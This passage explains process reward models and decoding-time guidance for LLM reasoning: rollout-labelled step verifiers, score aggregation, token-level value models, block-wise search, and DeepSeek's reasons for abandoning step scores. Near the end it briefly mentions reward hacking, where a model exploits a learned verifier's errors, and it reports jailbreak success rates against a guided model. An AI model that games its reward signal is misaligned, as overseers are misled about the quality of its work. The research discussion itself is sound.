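Human marking on this scale is expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the marker with rollouts. From the end of each step, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote eight completions, and a program compared their answers with the known one. If $c$ of $n$ completions succeed, the step can receive either of two labels:

$$y_{\text{soft}}=\frac{c}{n},\qquad y_{\text{hard}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c\ge 1\\ 0 & \text{if } c=0\end{cases}$$

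The soft label estimates the value function, while the hard label records whether the correct answer could still be reached. Wang and colleagues trained on hard labels because these fit an ordinary language-model training set-up, and they labelled about 440,000 solutions this way.

When a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model generated 256 solutions to each competition problem, majority voting chose the right answer 39.4% of the time, an outcome verifier 40.4% and the step-level verifier 44.5%. With a DeepSeek model of similar size, the figures were 45.4%, 45.3% and 47.0%. On school-level problems, the step-level verifier beat the outcome verifier by only about one percentage point. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to shorter solutions.

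Rollout labels are noisy. For a step with true success rate $p$, the soft label from $n$ rollouts has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Ten rollouts at a true rate of 0.5 give an error of about 0.16, so a label of 0.3 or 0.7 would not be unusual. Reducing the error to 0.05 takes 100 rollouts per step.

Training on many steps averages out much of this random noise, but it cannot remove the leniency of hard labels. In the milk example, 5% of rollouts recovered from the wrong sign. The chance that at least one of eight recovers is $1-0.95^8$, or 34%, so the hard label would pass this wrong step about a third of the time. Conversely, if a problem is so hard that only 5% of completions succeed after a good step, the label marks that step wrong about two-thirds of the time.

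OmegaPRM reduces the computation by using binary search to look for the first error. If rollouts from the midpoint still succeed, the error is probably in the second half, and the search continues there. A 32-step solution then needs about five checks instead of 32.

### Step labels from a language model

A language model can also grade the steps directly. It reads the solution once instead of generating many completions, and it can identify a bad step even when later steps would reach the right answer by luck. But it may miss the kinds of mistakes it would make itself.

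Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a step-level verifier from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses both methods. Its training data include a solution only when the rollouts and the judge agree on where the error is. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call this consensus filtering in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*. The two methods fail for different reasons, so their agreement is better evidence than either verdict alone. But the filter probably discards many of the hard cases, where examples would help a verifier most.

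*SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2026) makes the judge's task easier by giving it a reference solution. For each step, the judge finds the related lines of the reference and explains how the step compares with them before giving a verdict. Labelling steps this way used less than half as many tokens as tree search. The resulting verifier improved accuracy modestly. With 256 samples per competition problem from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, a majority vote scored 30.5%, a vote weighted by an outcome verifier 31.2% and one weighted by the step-level verifier 32.4%.

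### From step scores to a choice

The simplest use of a step-level verifier is to rank finished solutions. All the results so far come from this use, so they show that step scores are informative but not that they help during generation.

In beam search, step-level verifiers score lines while the model is still writing. For the milk problem, the model might propose eight versions of the first line, keep the two with the best scores, and propose four continuations of each. The search can then drop a line with a wrong sign before the model writes the other three. But the verifier may also discard a good line, which the search cannot recover. When Uesato and colleagues tried choosing after every step in early experiments, final-answer errors were one to two percentage points higher than when they ranked finished solutions.

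Tree search keeps all the partial solutions, so it can return to earlier ones. It extends a branch that looks promising or that it has rarely tried, and uses the results of later steps to revise the scores of earlier ones. An early misjudgement then does less damage, but the search needs many more calls to both models.

A search can compare unfinished solutions by their latest step scores, but ranking complete ones requires a single number for each. The method of combining the scores can decide the winner, as three invented solutions show:

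| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 | **0.21** | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| B | ten steps, each 0.85 | 0.20 | **0.85** | 0.85 |
| C | 0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.50 | **0.95** |

Each rule picks a different solution. Lightman and colleagues use the product, which is correct if each score is the probability that a step is right given that all earlier steps were right. The product penalises long solutions because even small doubts multiply. Solution B has no suspicious step and still loses to A, which has a bad one. Wang and colleagues use the minimum, which avoids this penalty but judges a solution only by its worst step, so a solution with five equally bad steps scores the same as a solution with one.

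Using the last score makes sense when each score rates the whole prefix, as a value function does. In that case, the model may have started Solution C with even odds of solving a hard problem and since got past the difficulty. Multiplying the scores would count the early uncertainty against the solution several times. Rizvi and colleagues use the last score, citing earlier evidence that it works better in practice.

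Another option is to train the verifier so that the product rule is valid. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, have it predict $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ puts the right answer out of reach given that no earlier step has done so. The probability that a solution of $T$ steps is still sound at the end, and the probability that it first fails at step $z$, are then

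$$S_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t),\qquad P(z)=h_z\prod_{t=1}^{z-1}(1-h_t)$$

If solution A's scores are values of $1-h_t$, the chance that the third step is the first fatal one is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 60%. Training raises $S_T$ for correct solutions. For incorrect ones, it lowers $S_T$ and raises $P(z)$ at the labelled step.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in beam search on 500 competition problems, using a Qwen2.5-Math model with 1.5 billion parameters. At the largest search size, $N=100$, accuracy was 58.0% with an ordinary step-level verifier, 58.1% with an outcome verifier used on unfinished solutions, and 63.0% with the new verifier. All three verifiers learned from the same solutions, so step labels alone did not improve accuracy in this search, but giving the scores a consistent meaning raised it by about five points.

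### Verifiers that write a critique first

The verifiers described so far produce a number directly. A critique-writing verifier first explains, in words, whether the step follows, and then answers yes or no. Its score comes from the probabilities of the two answers. With $q_{\text{yes}}$ and $q_{\text{no}}$ for the model's raw scores for those tokens,

$$r_t=\frac{e^{q_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{q_{\text{yes}}}+e^{q_{\text{no}}}}$$

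The critique lets the verifier redo a calculation or reread the question before scoring the step. For "68 + 18 = 86", the verifier might write that the sum is correct but the question requires subtraction. GenPRM is one such verifier, which writes out reasoning or program code as a check before scoring. Zheng and colleagues report that its scores are steadier when it can use more computation for checking. The critique also identifies the error, so a person can confirm it.

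ThinkPRM was trained on critiques written by a stronger model. According to Rizvi and colleagues, its developers kept only the critiques whose verdicts matched the human labels in PRM800K. The dataset was thus still useful for filtering critiques two years after its release, but Rizvi and colleagues object that such labels may not exist in other fields.

Scoring whole steps makes it practical to critique each candidate. If a critique takes 200 tokens, comparing four versions of each line in the milk solution requires 16 critiques, or 3,200 tokens. Comparing ten candidates for each of the solution's 80 tokens would require 800 critiques, or 160,000 tokens, and most would be about fragments such as "68 +" that leave little to critique.

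The approach also suits tasks where arithmetic is not the main difficulty. *PRO-Step* (2026) applies it to questions that a model answers by searching documents. The verifier has to check whether a step is logical and whether the retrieved passages support it.

### Finding the faulty step without step labels

Several recent methods try to learn step scores from final answers alone. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle that a solution is wrong exactly when at least one step is wrong. Its verifier gives each prefix a probability $p_t$ of containing an error, and the obvious estimate of the probability that the whole solution is wrong is the largest $p_t$.

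That version failed. The last prefix contains the entire solution, so the verifier learned to predict the outcome there and reported almost no risk at any earlier step. Jia and colleagues replaced the maximum with a weighted average, in which more suspicious prefixes count for more:

$$\hat p=\frac{\sum_t p_t\exp(p_t/\alpha)}{\sum_t \exp(p_t/\alpha)}$$

A small $\alpha$ puts nearly all the weight on the prefixes with the highest error probabilities, and a large one approaches a plain average. For error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the weighted average is 0.89 at $\alpha=0.2$ and 0.65 at $\alpha=1$. Every prefix keeps some weight, so the early ones still affect training.

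They tested the method on ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which people have marked the first error. The score is the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy at finding the exact first error in wrong solutions and its accuracy at passing correct ones. A verifier based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 40.2 with the new method and 27.8 with the rollout labels of Wang and colleagues, on the same training solutions. As one would expect from lenient labels, the rollout-trained verifier passed over 90% of correct solutions but found the first error in only 18.5% of wrong solutions to competition problems, and in 4.2% on the hardest set. The verifier trained with the new method found the first error in 33.4% and 11.3%, which is better but still low.

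The advantage shrank when the task was to choose the best of several solutions. Averaged over three language models and three sample sizes, accuracy was 55.2% for the new method, 53.8% for rollout labels and 50.2% for a majority vote. Choosing an answer requires only that good solutions score higher than bad ones, and a verifier can often score them that way without locating the error.

A cleaner experiment replaced the step labels in PRM800K with one label per solution, recording whether the reasoning contained any error. A 4-billion-parameter verifier trained on these labels scored 64.3, close to the score of one trained on all the step labels. Verifiers may therefore not need step labels to produce useful step scores, if each solution's label reflects the reasoning and not just the answer. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their method still trails verifiers trained on human step labels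 when it is trained only on final-answer labels.

### Making step scores more reliable

A rollout-trained verifier can also be wrong because it learned from a different model's rollouts. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error in two. Let $r$ be the verifier's score for a prefix, $q_A$ the success rate of the model that wrote the training rollouts, and $q_B$ that of the model now being steered:

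$$r-q_B=(r-q_A)+(q_A-q_B)$$

The first bracket is ordinary prediction error. The second remains even when the verifier is perfect. If a strong model succeeds from a given step 80% of the time and a weak model succeeds 40% of the time, a verifier trained on the strong model's rollouts will overrate that step by 40 percentage points for the weak model.

BayesianPRM gives one model several scoring heads. A small network learns from held-out rollouts how much weight to give each head for a given prefix. The method then multiplies each head's weight by $e^{-r_m/\beta}$, where $r_m$ is that head's score, so that lower scores count for more. With three equally weighted heads scoring 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 and $\beta=0.2$, the combined score falls from 0.70 to about 0.58. The combined score does not change if all the heads give the same score, so the correction mainly penalises steps on which their scores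 differ.

On four benchmarks of problems with images, Qiao and colleagues' method reduced the average gap between predicted and observed success rates from 0.26, for a standard step-level verifier, to 0.19. Accuracy when choosing the best of 16 solutions rose from 55.0% to 56.5%, compared with 54.3% for a majority vote. The scores became considerably more accurate, but the choices improved only slightly. If a verifier overrates every candidate by the same amount, correcting that error doesn't change which candidate ranks first.

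### Sentences as steps for human preferences

Advice and conversation can be scored sentence by sentence, since they have no lines of working. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, argue that a sentence carries enough meaning to be scored usefully, while a single token often doesn't. A separate model finds the sentence boundaries, because a full stop can also appear in a decimal number or a line of code.

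Each sentence $c_i$ receives the change in the prefix score that it causes, and a weighted sum gives the reward of the whole reply:

$$\hat r(c_i)=r(x,c_{1:i})-r(x,c_{1:i-1}),\qquad r(x,y)=\sum_i w_i\,\hat r(c_i)$$

In one of their examples, a student is thinking of dropping out of college. The reply gives two sentences of practical advice and then remarks that school is often dull. If the prefix scores are 0 before the reply and 1.0, 1.8 and 1.2 after the three sentences (invented numbers), the sentence scores are the changes between them: 1.0, 0.8 and −0.6.

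If the weights are all equal, the intermediate scores cancel, and the sum depends only on the scores at the start and the end. The model would then be an ordinary reward model for complete replies. Qiu and colleagues therefore let the model learn the weights by comparing each prefix with the full reply. Training needs only the usual preference comparisons and the Bradley-Terry loss, with no labels for individual sentences.

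On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two replies higher, the sentence-level model beat a model that scores whole replies by 2.7% on average and by more than 4% on reasoning. When used to pick the best of 32 replies, its win rate was more than five points higher than the baseline's. The gains again depended on how the scores were combined, as a version that used raw prefix scores and a plain average did worse than the model that scores whole replies.

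Qiu and colleagues also trained language models with these rewards. The model trained on sentence scores won 58.5% of comparisons with one trained on whole-reply scores, but only 51.4% after correcting for length, so longer replies explain much of the difference. It won 76.5% of comparisons with a model trained on sentence scores that came from the whole-reply reward model. This supports the earlier warning that a reward model trained on complete answers can misjudge unfinished ones. None of these experiments used sentence scores to guide a reply as it was being written, so the evidence for doing so in conversation remains indirect.

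### Reasoning that corrects itself

The most serious objection to scoring whole steps is that long reasoning does not divide neatly into them. A current reasoning model may try an approach, abandon it and return to it later. A blank line in such text may fall in the middle of a thought, and a wrong statement may do no harm because the model retracts it.

Rules based on the first error handle self-correction badly. Suppose the milk solution begins "68 + 18 = 86", continues "No, fewer means subtract: 50" and is correct from there on. Under the labelling rule of Uesato and colleagues, every line counts as incorrect. If the solution's score is the product or minimum of its step scores, the low first score keeps it low, and the solution may lose to one that contains a subtler mistake and never corrects it.

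One reply is to redefine a good step. Under the marking guide for *VersaPRM*, a step can be good if it corrects an earlier mistake, or if it is a reasonable attempt that later proves to be a dead end. Value scores also allow for corrections. In the milk problem, the value would drop after the wrong sign and recover with the correction, so the last score would be fair.

Jia and colleagues suggest scoring only the claims that the model still relies on. They would represent the reasoning as a graph in which each claim points to the claims derived from it, delete whatever the model has retracted, and write out the rest as an ordinary solution for the verifier. A step is helpful if it lowers the estimated probability of error. They have not tested this, and building the graph may be the hard part, since a model does not always make clear which earlier claims it has retracted.

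AdaptiveStep, one of the methods Zheng and colleagues survey, sets step boundaries by the model's confidence instead of the text's formatting, so uncertain passages get closer attention. A decoder can also compare fixed-length blocks of text instead of steps.

These replies are plausible, but the main results for step-level verifiers come from short solutions without backtracking. Wang and colleagues limited sequences to 512 tokens, and the longest solutions Jia and colleagues generated for their comparison of Qwen answers were 1,024 tokens. A reasoning model can generate many times that number of tokens on a single problem and change its approach several times.

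## The case for choosing between longer blocks

Even when a long chain of reasoning has no reliable step boundaries, a decoder can sample several continuations of a set length from the same prefix, say 32 or 4,096 tokens, keep the one with the highest score and continue from there. Each continuation already contains some of the consequences of its first tokens, so the scorer has more information than it would from a single new token. The decoder can still drop a bad continuation long before the answer is complete.

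A block may end in the middle of a sentence or a sum, so the scorer must handle prefixes that end at any token. Developers therefore usually train it on every token, even though the decoder uses it only at the end of each block.

### Training on every token

Cobbe and colleagues provided early evidence for this kind of training. Predicting success after every token is harder than judging a finished solution, since a right and a wrong solution may begin with the same words. But their token-level verifier eventually outperformed the one that made a single prediction per solution. They also found that a large language model with a small verifier did much better than a small model with a large verifier. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a scorer that needs little compute, though they suspect that their verifiers often relied on coarse cues instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly.

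In that scheme every token of a solution gets the same label, the outcome of the whole solution. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Supervised Value Models for Enhancing Mathematical Problem-Solving Capabilities of Large Language Models*, kept the training on every token but changed the labels. They sample many solutions to each problem and compare those that begin with the same words:

$$\text{label}(y_{1:t})=\frac{\text{number of correct solutions that begin with }y_{1:t}}{\text{number of all solutions that begin with }y_{1:t}}$$

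Suppose three sampled solutions to the milk problem begin with "68". One continues with a plus sign and ends at the wrong answer, 742 dollars. The other two continue with a minus sign, but only one reaches the correct answer, 616 dollars, because the other adds up the total wrongly. The label for "68" is 1/3, since one of the three solutions is correct. The label is 0 from the plus sign onwards. From the minus sign it is 1/2 until the two solutions diverge, then 1 for the correct solution and 0 for the incorrect one. These labels estimate the value function without extra rollouts.

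Lee and colleagues argue that rollout labels for whole steps make a verifier too harsh. If a step begins well but goes wrong in its last few tokens, the whole step counts as wrong, and the verifier learns to underrate promising steps. On school-level problems, their verifier rejected correct solutions 8 to 14 percentage points less often than one trained by the Math-Shepherd method, and its approvals were about as reliable. Harshness matters most in beam search, which cannot recover a step it has dropped. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fine-tuned on mathematics.

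| Verifier | School-level, best of 256 | School-level, beam search | Competition, best of 256 | Competition, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 87.4 | 87.8 | 36.4 | 36.8 |
| Step-level | 88.6 | 86.7 | 37.3 | 36.8 |
| Token-supervised | 89.0 | 88.7 | 37.4 | 39.3 |

The step-level verifier was less accurate when guiding a search than when ranking finished solutions, as the argument predicts. The search used about a sixth of the computation of best-of-256. With a Llama 3 model on competition problems, the step-level verifier was the best of the three at ranking finished solutions, scoring 44.4% against 43.4% for the token-supervised verifier. In beam search, it scored 42.2% against the token-supervised verifier's 45.0%. The decoder chose between steps in all these searches, so the results are evidence about how to train a scorer, not where to apply it.

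The advantage over the outcome verifier is harder to explain. If both use squared error, training on the separate outcomes 0, 0 and 1 pulls the prediction for "68" towards 1/3, just as training on the averaged label does. Over the whole training set the two losses differ only by a constant, so averaging can help only by making individual training updates less noisy. Sampled solutions also diverge quickly, and once a prefix is unique to one solution, its label is that solution's outcome. Lee and colleagues' measurements fit this, as the typical error in predicted values fell from 0.281 to 0.258 for the original Mistral model and from 0.247 to 0.241 for the fine-tuned one.

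### Controlled Decoding in blocks

Mudgal and colleagues used a scorer trained on every token to choose between blocks. Their procedure samples $K$ continuations of $M$ tokens from the reference model, keeps the one that gives the reply so far the highest estimated value, and repeats until the chosen block ends the reply. When $M$ covers the whole reply, the procedure becomes best-of-$K$. $K$ and $M$ determine how strongly the scorer influences the reply, so there is no guidance strength $\lambda$ to set.

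With reply length as the reward, choosing among 6 candidates per block gave about the same length and KL divergence as choosing the best of 50 complete replies. So few candidates can suffice because each block is chosen separately. If a reply has three blocks, a random reply has a 1 in 216 chance of having a block from the top sixth in all three positions. Block selection can look for a good first block, then a good second and a good third, while generating only as many tokens as six complete replies. It also lets a user start reading after $M$ tokens, whereas best-of-$K$ cannot show anything until every candidate is complete.

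Only the scorer trained with CD-Q achieved this. CD-FUDGE did much worse when choosing between blocks, and Mudgal and colleagues suspect that its noisier predictions were the cause. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores tends to favour the candidate the scorer overrates most.

Token-level guidance had gained little on helpfulness and harmlessness, but block selection with the same scorers improved replies substantially, judged by how often a larger PaLM 2 model preferred the guided reply to an unguided one. Still, it didn't match best-of-$K$ with either scorer. On summaries of Reddit posts, block selection beat IPO, a relative of DPO, but again fell short of best-of-$K$. The gap is probably partly due to the scorers, which were less accurate than the reward model that best-of-$K$ uses directly.

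Block selection also combines well with training. When Mudgal and colleagues applied it to a model already trained with DPO, 8 candidates per block gave about the same result as 32 on the model without DPO training. With only 4 candidates, though, choosing between blocks and choosing between complete replies worked equally well on the DPO model.

A decoder can also work at both levels. Integrated Value Guidance uses one value function to adjust token probabilities as the model writes and another to choose between the resulting chunks.

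### What each choice costs in KL divergence

Choosing the best of $K$ blocks changes the model's output distribution by an amount that depends only on $K$, provided no two candidates tie. Let $u$ be the fraction of the reference model's blocks that score lower than a given block. For a randomly sampled block, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $K$ it has density $Ku^{K-1}$, because any of the $K$ candidates may win and the other $K-1$ must all score lower. The KL divergence for one choice is therefore

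$$\int_0^1 Ku^{K-1}\log\big(Ku^{K-1}\big)\,du=\log K-\frac{K-1}{K}$$

Ties can only reduce this figure. A reply of $L$ tokens takes $\lceil L/M\rceil$ choices, where the brackets mean rounding up, and the contributions add:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\le\Big(\log K-\frac{K-1}{K}\Big)\Big\lceil\frac{L}{M}\Big\rceil$$

With four candidates, each choice adds at most 0.64. The bound for a 128-token reply is therefore about 2.5 with four blocks of 32 tokens and about 10.2 with sixteen blocks of 8. Mudgal and colleagues restricted their comparisons to values below 10, because beyond that a steered model shows clear signs of overfitting to the reward. The formula also fits their result on length. The bound is 2.88 for a reply of three blocks with six candidates each, and 2.93 for the best of 50 complete replies.

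When Mudgal and colleagues varied the block size on helpfulness and harmlessness, smaller blocks generally gave a worse trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. Choosing between 8-token blocks adds as much to the upper bound on KL divergence as choosing between 32-token blocks, but shorter candidates tend to differ less in quality, so each choice improves the response less. Some of the disadvantage may arise because they used this bound to measure divergence for block selection. Short samples from the same prefix are more often identical, and choosing between identical candidates changes nothing, so the bound overstates the true divergence most for the smallest blocks. They did not test blocks longer than 32 tokens, reasoning that the efficiency gain over best-of-$K$ would disappear.

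### Long reasoning in blocks of 4,096 tokens

A solution from one of DeepSeek's reasoning models typically contains hundreds of line breaks, so labelling every line with rollouts would take a lot of compute. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025; not the Math-Shepherd group), does not use steps.

To make their training data, they collected 14 solutions to each problem from DeepSeek models of four sizes and cut each solution at four random places. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote a new ending from each cut, and a program checked the answer. After removing problems that the small model never solved, they had 2.5 million reasoning traces for about 45,000 problems. A value model, also with 1.5 billion parameters, learned to predict at every token of these endings whether the solution would finish correctly, finish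 incorrectly or reach the length limit before finishing. $V$ is the probability it gives to finishing correctly.

The method runs beam search over blocks of 4,096 tokens. With a budget of 256 generations, it keeps 128 partial solutions, samples two alternative next blocks for each, and retains the better half of the resulting 256. At larger budgets it divides the partial solutions among several independent searches, which keeps them more varied. When all the solutions are complete, a vote weighted by the value model picks the answer. The length limit is 16,384 tokens and the guided solutions averaged 11,219, so a typical solution spans only about three blocks.

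The test problems came from two American school contests, the AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, in 2024 and 2025. The smallest DeepSeek model solved 19.4% of them in a single attempt and 39.7% with a majority vote over 256 solutions. The table shows average accuracy at the same budget when a scorer only weighted the votes on finished solutions and when it also guided the search.

| Scorer | Weighted vote | Block search and weighted vote |
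|---|---|---|
| Value model | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| Reward model trained on comparisons from the same data | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| Math-Shepherd, step-level | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, step-level | 39.8% | 40.2% |

The value model did best in both columns, but the weighted vote already accounted for most of its lead over the majority vote. Search added 2.5 points, or three problems out of 120. The step-level verifiers' low scores are weak evidence about steps as such, because their developers trained them on much shorter solutions, and Wang and colleagues think DeepSeek's long ones were too unfamiliar. Surprisingly, the reward model in the second row also improved the search, even though it learned only from comparisons of complete solutions, which in theory leaves its scores for unfinished text unconstrained.

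A more direct test kept the search and the final vote but chose the intermediate blocks at random. At every budget, this was less accurate than letting the value model choose, so scoring unfinished solutions helped. The benefit appeared only when the search ended with the weighted vote, not when it took the single highest-scoring solution. Wang and colleagues also varied the block size from 16 to 16,384 tokens on the 2024 AIME, and blocks of 4,096 worked best at all three budgets. They add that scoring every token would take more compute and could let the scorer's errors cascade.

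Some of the improvement may have come from more solutions finishing within the length limit. In some cases, up to half of the unguided solutions reached the limit, often without giving an answer. Guided solutions were 12% shorter on average. The value model gave higher values to direct deductions than to meandering ones, but it could fail to detect a serious mistake in fluent text. In one example, it gave a value of 0.337 to a block with a fatal algebraic error, higher than the values it gave to blocks with more obvious failures in other problems.

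The same small value model also guided larger models, but the gains shrank as the models grew. With a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 128 generations, block search scored 56.4%, against 50.5% for majority voting. With a 14-billion-parameter model and 64 generations, block search scored 61.0%, against 59.6% for majority voting, and on the 2025 AIME it did clearly worse, with 59.6% against 67.0%. The value model was trained only on the smallest model's rollouts, and for stronger models Wang and colleagues recommend training a new one on rollouts from a model of similar ability.

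### Letting the model's uncertainty place the boundaries

A boundary after every 32 or 4,096 tokens is simple but arbitrary. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, end a block where the language model becomes unsure what comes next. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token probabilities:

$$H_t=-\sum_v\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid x,y_{1:t-1})\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid x,y_{1:t-1})$$

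The entropy is zero when one token is certain, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. A language model is usually confident within a phrase or clause and less confident at the first token of a new one, so high entropy tends to mark the end of a unit of meaning. In the milk problem, the invented probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 after "68" give an entropy of 0.50. Once the model has written "68 − 18 =", the result might have a probability of 0.99, for an entropy of about 0.06. With a threshold of 0.3, a block would end at "68", and the next would contain the sign and the calculation that follows. The scorer could then compare "− 18 = 50" with "+ 18 = 86" instead of comparing the signs alone. Li and colleagues also cap the block length, for example at 32 tokens, so that a block cannot grow indefinitely while the entropy stays low.

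Their method samples one block at a time instead of comparing a fixed number. It accepts a block with probability

$$\min\Big(1,\;\exp\big((r-\tau)/\beta\big)\Big)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score for the text so far, including the new block, and $\tau$ is a threshold. With $\beta=0.5$, a block that falls 0.35 short of the threshold has about a 50% chance of acceptance. After a rejection the model writes another. The threshold rises as the reply grows, because longer prefixes tend to earn higher scores. An easy passage may therefore need only one sample, while a difficult one gets several.

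The scorer is an ordinary reward model trained on complete replies. Li and colleagues argue that it remains accurate on unfinished text if the text stops at the end of a unit of meaning. On HH-RLHF conversations, the reward model picked the preferred reply almost as accurately from such prefixes as from complete replies. Its scores for these prefixes also correlated more strongly with the final reward than its scores for prefixes made of fixed-length blocks. Assuming accuracy only at these stopping points is weaker than ARGS's assumption, which is that the reward model gives sensible scores for every prefix.

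Cascade Reward Sampling was also faster. It took 76 minutes to write 100 replies with LLaMA-7B, while token-level guidance and best-of-20 each took nearly four hours. For each reply, it called the reward model about 39 times and the language model about 833 times. Token-level guidance called the reward model 5,120 times, and best-of-20 called the language model 2,560 times. TreeBoN, which searches over segments of fixed length, took 96 minutes, so most of the time saved comes from working in segments of any kind.

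GPT-4 rated replies for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the average was 5.26 without guidance, 5.82 for ARGS, 6.05 for TreeBoN and 6.28 for Cascade Reward Sampling. Guidance had only a small effect on deliberately harmful requests. Attacks from one standard collection succeeded every time on the unguided LLaMA model and 93% of the time on the guided one. Block boundaries also fall in different places in each reply, which makes it harder to process many replies together, and Li and colleagues leave this problem open.

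AdaptiveStep uses a similar signal to divide reasoning into steps, and trains its verifier on those steps. A decoder can use the same signal to choose when to steer, letting the model generate without guidance when its confidence is high and calling the scorer only at uncertain tokens, such as the sign after "68". This avoids most of the calls that token-level guidance would make, but it cannot prevent mistakes at tokens where the model's confidence is high.

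### An ordinary language model as the scorer

All these scorers need training of some kind. Chegini and Feizi (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers*, do without it by letting a large language model judge the work of a small one. The small model samples $k$ chunks of $L$ tokens. The large model computes how probable it finds each chunk but writes nothing itself. For a chunk $c$ that follows the prefix $y_{1:t}$, the average log-probability under a model $\pi$ is

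$$\ell_\pi(c)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log\pi(c_j\mid x,y_{1:t},c_{1:j-1})$$

The simpler version of the method keeps the chunk with the highest $\ell_{\text{large}}$. The better version keeps the chunk with the highest difference, $\ell_{\text{large}}-\ell_{\text{small}}$. Suppose a stock phrase has an average log-probability of −0.2 under both models, while a useful calculation has −0.5 under the large model and −1.1 under the small one (invented numbers). The first rule picks the stock phrase, but the second picks the calculation because it is more likely under the large model than under the small one, giving a difference of 0.6 against 0 for the stock phrase.

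This design needs blocks of equal length. Chegini and Feizi found that the large model gives longer reasoning steps higher probabilities, even after averaging over their tokens, so a decoder that compared steps this way would favour long ones whatever their content. The higher probabilities may come from the pattern that Li and colleagues exploit. The first token of a step is the hardest to predict, and it counts for less in the average over a long step.

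They compared the second rule with a search guided by the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, and chose chunk lengths of 20 or 50 tokens so that both methods made a similar number of choices per solution. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with 32 candidates per choice. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored chunks for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored them for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

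| Test set | Qwen, step-level verifier | Qwen, chunks | Llama, step-level verifier | Llama, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school-level) | 92.3 | 92.5 | 77.3 | 83.9 |
| MATH (competition) | 69.8 | 69.6 | 46.8 | 46.2 |
| Minerva Math | 32.4 | 39.0 | 12.5 | 21.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 43.3 | 46.7 | 20.0 | 29.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 10.0 |

An untrained scorer thus did about as well as a specialised verifier, or better. The last two sets have only 40 and 30 problems, so the differences there are only a few answers. The gains on Minerva Math, and for Llama on the school-level problems, are larger than chance would easily explain.

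Chegini and Feizi also used the large model's probabilities to pick the best of several complete solutions. On MATH with the Qwen pair, accuracy fell from 55.8% to 52.6% as the number of samples grew. Using the same score to choose between chunks gave 68.2% with 32 candidates. They conclude that the timing of the choice caused the drop, not the scorer. Length probably contributed too, since complete solutions differ in length and so reintroduce the bias that chunks avoid.

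Guidance from an untrained scorer brings a small model close to the scorer's own accuracy. When a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model guided one with 7 billion, average accuracy came within 0.4 percentage points of the large model's own answers and within 1.5 points of search with the step-level verifier. The benefit is limited, though, since a developer who can run the large model might simply let it answer. The case for guidance is that scoring a chunk takes less time than writing it, because a model can score all the tokens in parallel but has to write them one at a time.

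Chunks of 10 or 20 tokens worked about equally well on the three test sets Chegini and Feizi examined, and on MATH so did chunks of 50. The 4,096-token blocks that suited DeepSeek's models are far longer, but those models' solutions are longer too, by almost as large a factor. With the Qwen pair, a solution involved 9 to 27 choices on average, depending on the test set, compared with about three in Value-Guided Search. In Controlled Decoding, a 128-token reply involves four choices at the largest block size tested. A block length that works well for one model and task is therefore a poor default for another whose answers are a hundred times as long.

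## The case for scoring only finished answers

Scoring only finished answers removes the need to choose a block length or define a step. It also makes the scorer's task easier, because rating a prefix requires predicting how the model will continue. Sometimes a program can do the scoring, by comparing the result of the milk problem with 616 during training or by running generated code against tests when the model is in use. A new mathematics question has no answer key, so the decoder still needs a vote or a learned verifier.

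Scoring only finished answers doesn't penalize late corrections. A solution that begins with the mistaken step "68 + 18 = 86" but is later corrected and ends at 616 counts as fully correct. The decoder also can't discard a good beginning by mistake. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that all methods that compare only complete samples have this advantage.

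Learned outcome verifiers also do well outside mathematics. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared four kinds of verifier across 14 subject areas. An outcome verifier that writes a critique before scoring improved results in every area. The version that critiques each step was not competitive, apparently because it learned from unreliable automatic step labels. Among verifiers that output a number directly, the outcome and step-level versions performed about equally well.

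### Why DeepSeek gave up step scores

DeepSeek tried step-level verifiers and tree search while developing its reasoning model R1, and dropped both. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons for dropping the verifiers. First, general reasoning doesn't divide clearly into small steps. Second, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and people cannot label enough steps. Third, a model trained against a learned verifier ends up exploiting the verifier's errors (reward hacking), and retraining the verifier to prevent this takes more computation and complicates training.

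Tree search ran into other problems. Text can continue in far more ways than a chess game, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each node, but this could leave the model stuck in local optima. The search also relied on a value model at every step, and DeepSeek found it hard to train one accurate enough for the system to keep improving.

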